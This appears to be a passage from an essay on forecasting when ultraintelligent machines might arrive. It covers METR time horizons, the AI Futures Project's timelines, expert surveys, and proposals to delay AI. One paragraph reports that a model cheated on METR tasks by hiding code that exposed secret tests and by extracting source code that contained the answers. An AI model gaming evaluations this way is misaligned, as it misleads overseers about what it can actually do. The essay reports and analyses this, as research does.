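| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Guess | Missed |
| Licklider, 1960 | Machines alone do much thinking of military value | 1980 | Air Force study group | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | Guess, with a cost based on neurons | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Opinion, informed by neuron counts and component speeds | Missed |
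| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | History of computers | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Hardware trend | Open |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Million-dollar computer fast enough for the simplest neurons | 2019 | Price trend | Missed |

### METR's time horizons

Modern forecasters have something that Good and Vinge lacked, a record of what AI systems can do. METR gives a system many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. It then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

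P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. If β is 1 and h is 16 hours, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to four hours. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can safely leave the system to do two days' work.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. If the horizon now doubles every four months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in the middle of 2028. At one doubling every seven months, as in the longer record from 2019 to 2025, it will reach that length in 2030.

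These dates depend on measurements that have become much less reliable. METR's tasks were too short to measure time horizons above 16 hours well. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes credits the model with tasks it never solved properly, but counting them as failures may leave out tasks it could have solved honestly.

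METR has since broadened its tests. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more evidence about the abilities that matter for automating AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

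The November tests included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially at some work but remained weaker at work that needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

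Real work may be harder for AI than the test tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour tidy tasks. He compares the forecasts with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. In those records, the length of task that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicted. This is a serious objection to using the trend to forecast dates, although the records cover only a few months at one company.

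Even perfect measurements of machines' time horizons would not give a date for ultraintelligence. The scale measures tasks by how long people need to complete them, so it can't include a problem that no person could ever solve. A machine could have a horizon of a year and still do nothing that a good engineer couldn't do in that year.

### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its forecasters usually date narrower milestones, such as the "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029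 to mid-2028.

Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast about six months earlier. That shift reflects a change of opinion, since nobody had measured the requirement.

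In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in August and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means no help, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two. This measure is closer to the event in question, but it requires an accurate estimate of the speed-up, which people judge badly.

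The forecast changed again in November, after METR estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding progress up 1.7 times, which put the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Unless somebody deliberately slows progress, they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone an even chance of happening before 2029.

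Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75. The findings are compatible, because progress can start late and then accelerate. But the new date depends on a hurried calculation from a very uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

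Outsiders also cannot fully check the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks from the published version. Mowshowitz accepts that progress has sped up but is more cautious about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

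Larger panels give later dates for more demanding events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, meaning AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80 per cent likely. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), and an even chance only at a later date.

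In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass several written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car, so its date depends partly on progress in robotics.

A question's wording can affect forecasts more than evidence does. In 2023 AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer gave an even chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the median was 2116, though an occupation is presumably a collection of tasks. The two answers are inconsistent, so at least one of the medians is a poor guide to what the researchers believed.

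| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best humans without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a robotic task | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats strong professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
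| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |

On a loose enough definition, ultraintelligence has already arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects people to look back on about September 2026 as when AGI was created, perhaps with GPT-6 Astra. The organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 test replied that even a perfect score on their closed puzzles would not prove that AGI had been created.

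### Separate dates for separate events

None of the events in that table is ultraintelligence as Good defined it. A machine could match professionals in every office job without far surpassing the best of them, or be superhuman at AI research but poor at writing novels. An intelligence explosion also needs a separate forecast. It could begin before AGI, since a program could improve its own code without being able to assemble a model car, or progress could continue at its usual pace after AGI arrives.

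Forecasters have long treated human-level AI and ultraintelligence as separate steps. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff gave dates for six milestones, from a general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond those of one person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued separately that human-level AI might well come before 2100 and that an intelligence explosion would probably follow.

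Suppose somebody thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032. If it does, they give a 40 per cent chance that AI research becomes ten times as fast within the next three years. With such an explosion, they think there is a 60 per cent chance that it produces an ultraintelligent machine in that time, since the gains might stay confined to programming. Without one, they give it 5 per cent. The chance that AGI arrives by 2032 and leads to ultraintelligence within three years is then

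0.5 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.135

This person would think AGI as likely as not by 2032, but would give this path less than a one-in-seven chance of leading to ultraintelligence by about 2035. Although the probabilities are only illustrative, a reader who treats a date for AGI as a date for ultraintelligence is in effect assuming that the last three are at or near 100 per cent.

Forecasts differ widely on how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in about a year, and at 65 per cent of that pace it would take about eighteen months. Müller and Bostrom surveyed AI researchers and others in 2012 and 2013. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 per cent chance that they would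 within thirty. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that nobody could tell whether human-level AI would take a couple of decades or centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker.

### Which route comes first?

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will do the best AI research more than twenty years before a child chosen as an embryo in 2027 could contribute. Stronger methods would take longer. If iterated embryo selection, for example, took ten years to develop and five to carry out, and the children needed another 25 to grow up and train, they would start work in about 2066.

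Emulation has no comparable timetable, because researchers still lack a map of a human brain and a proven way to turn such a map into a working program. An emulated person before the 2040s would be very surprising unless AI did much of the work.

The order is less certain under slower forecasts. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right, children chosen as embryos today could start their careers at about the time AGI arrives, but they would probably be too few and too little enhanced to make much difference.

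AI could also speed up the other routes. Bostrom listed human enhancement and uploading among the technologies a superintelligence could develop quickly. He thought imitating the brain was more certain to succeed eventually, but that a less natural approach might well succeed sooner. The leading systems of 2026 fit that expectation.

### Delaying AI for better minds

Some people want intelligence amplification to come before the ultraintelligent machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development by treaty, and they suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, because much cleverer researchers might be able to build a safe machine, or at least recognise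 when a plan for one would not work. Others have proposed emulating brains first for the same reason.

Vinge argued in 1993 that no ban on superintelligence could hold, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports him. More than fifty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, nine countries have nuclear weapons, which is far fewer than many people feared but more than the treaty was meant to allow. A ban on superintelligence, though, might fail completely if one country or company broke it.

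Enforcement would also get harder with time. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4's training used about twenty times that many, by outside estimates. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as GPT-4 could be trained within the limit in less than three years. The draft would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well, but research by a few people is much harder to detect than a data centre.

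The ban would have to stay in force until the 2060s, through many changes of government, to allow time for strongly enhanced researchers. A method that worked on adults could shorten the wait, but none is in sight. Companies have shown that they can hold back a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but such delays last months.

It is not clear that enhanced people would be safer. MIRI acknowledged in 2013 that enhanced people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would be a safer path, but he came to worry that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Because humans evolved to compete, often violently, he thought a mind built from nothing might be kinder.

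Enhancement's slowness is an advantage here, because other people would have time to see what enhanced people were like and respond. Enhanced people would also grow up in human families, and any who misused their abilities would face others of similar ability. Emulations would offer less protection, because an owner could copy them and speed them up, and because what researchers learned about the brain might help someone build the AI they were trying to delay.

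Delay has drawbacks too. Good began his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". About 60 million people die every year, so a forty-year delay would result in roughly 2.5 billion avoidable deaths if the machine could have prevented them all. For someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 30 percentage points. The real threshold is lower because no machine could prevent every death at once, and it is much lower for anyone who also counts future generations. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he suspected "survival" in his 1965 claim should be replaced by "extinction".
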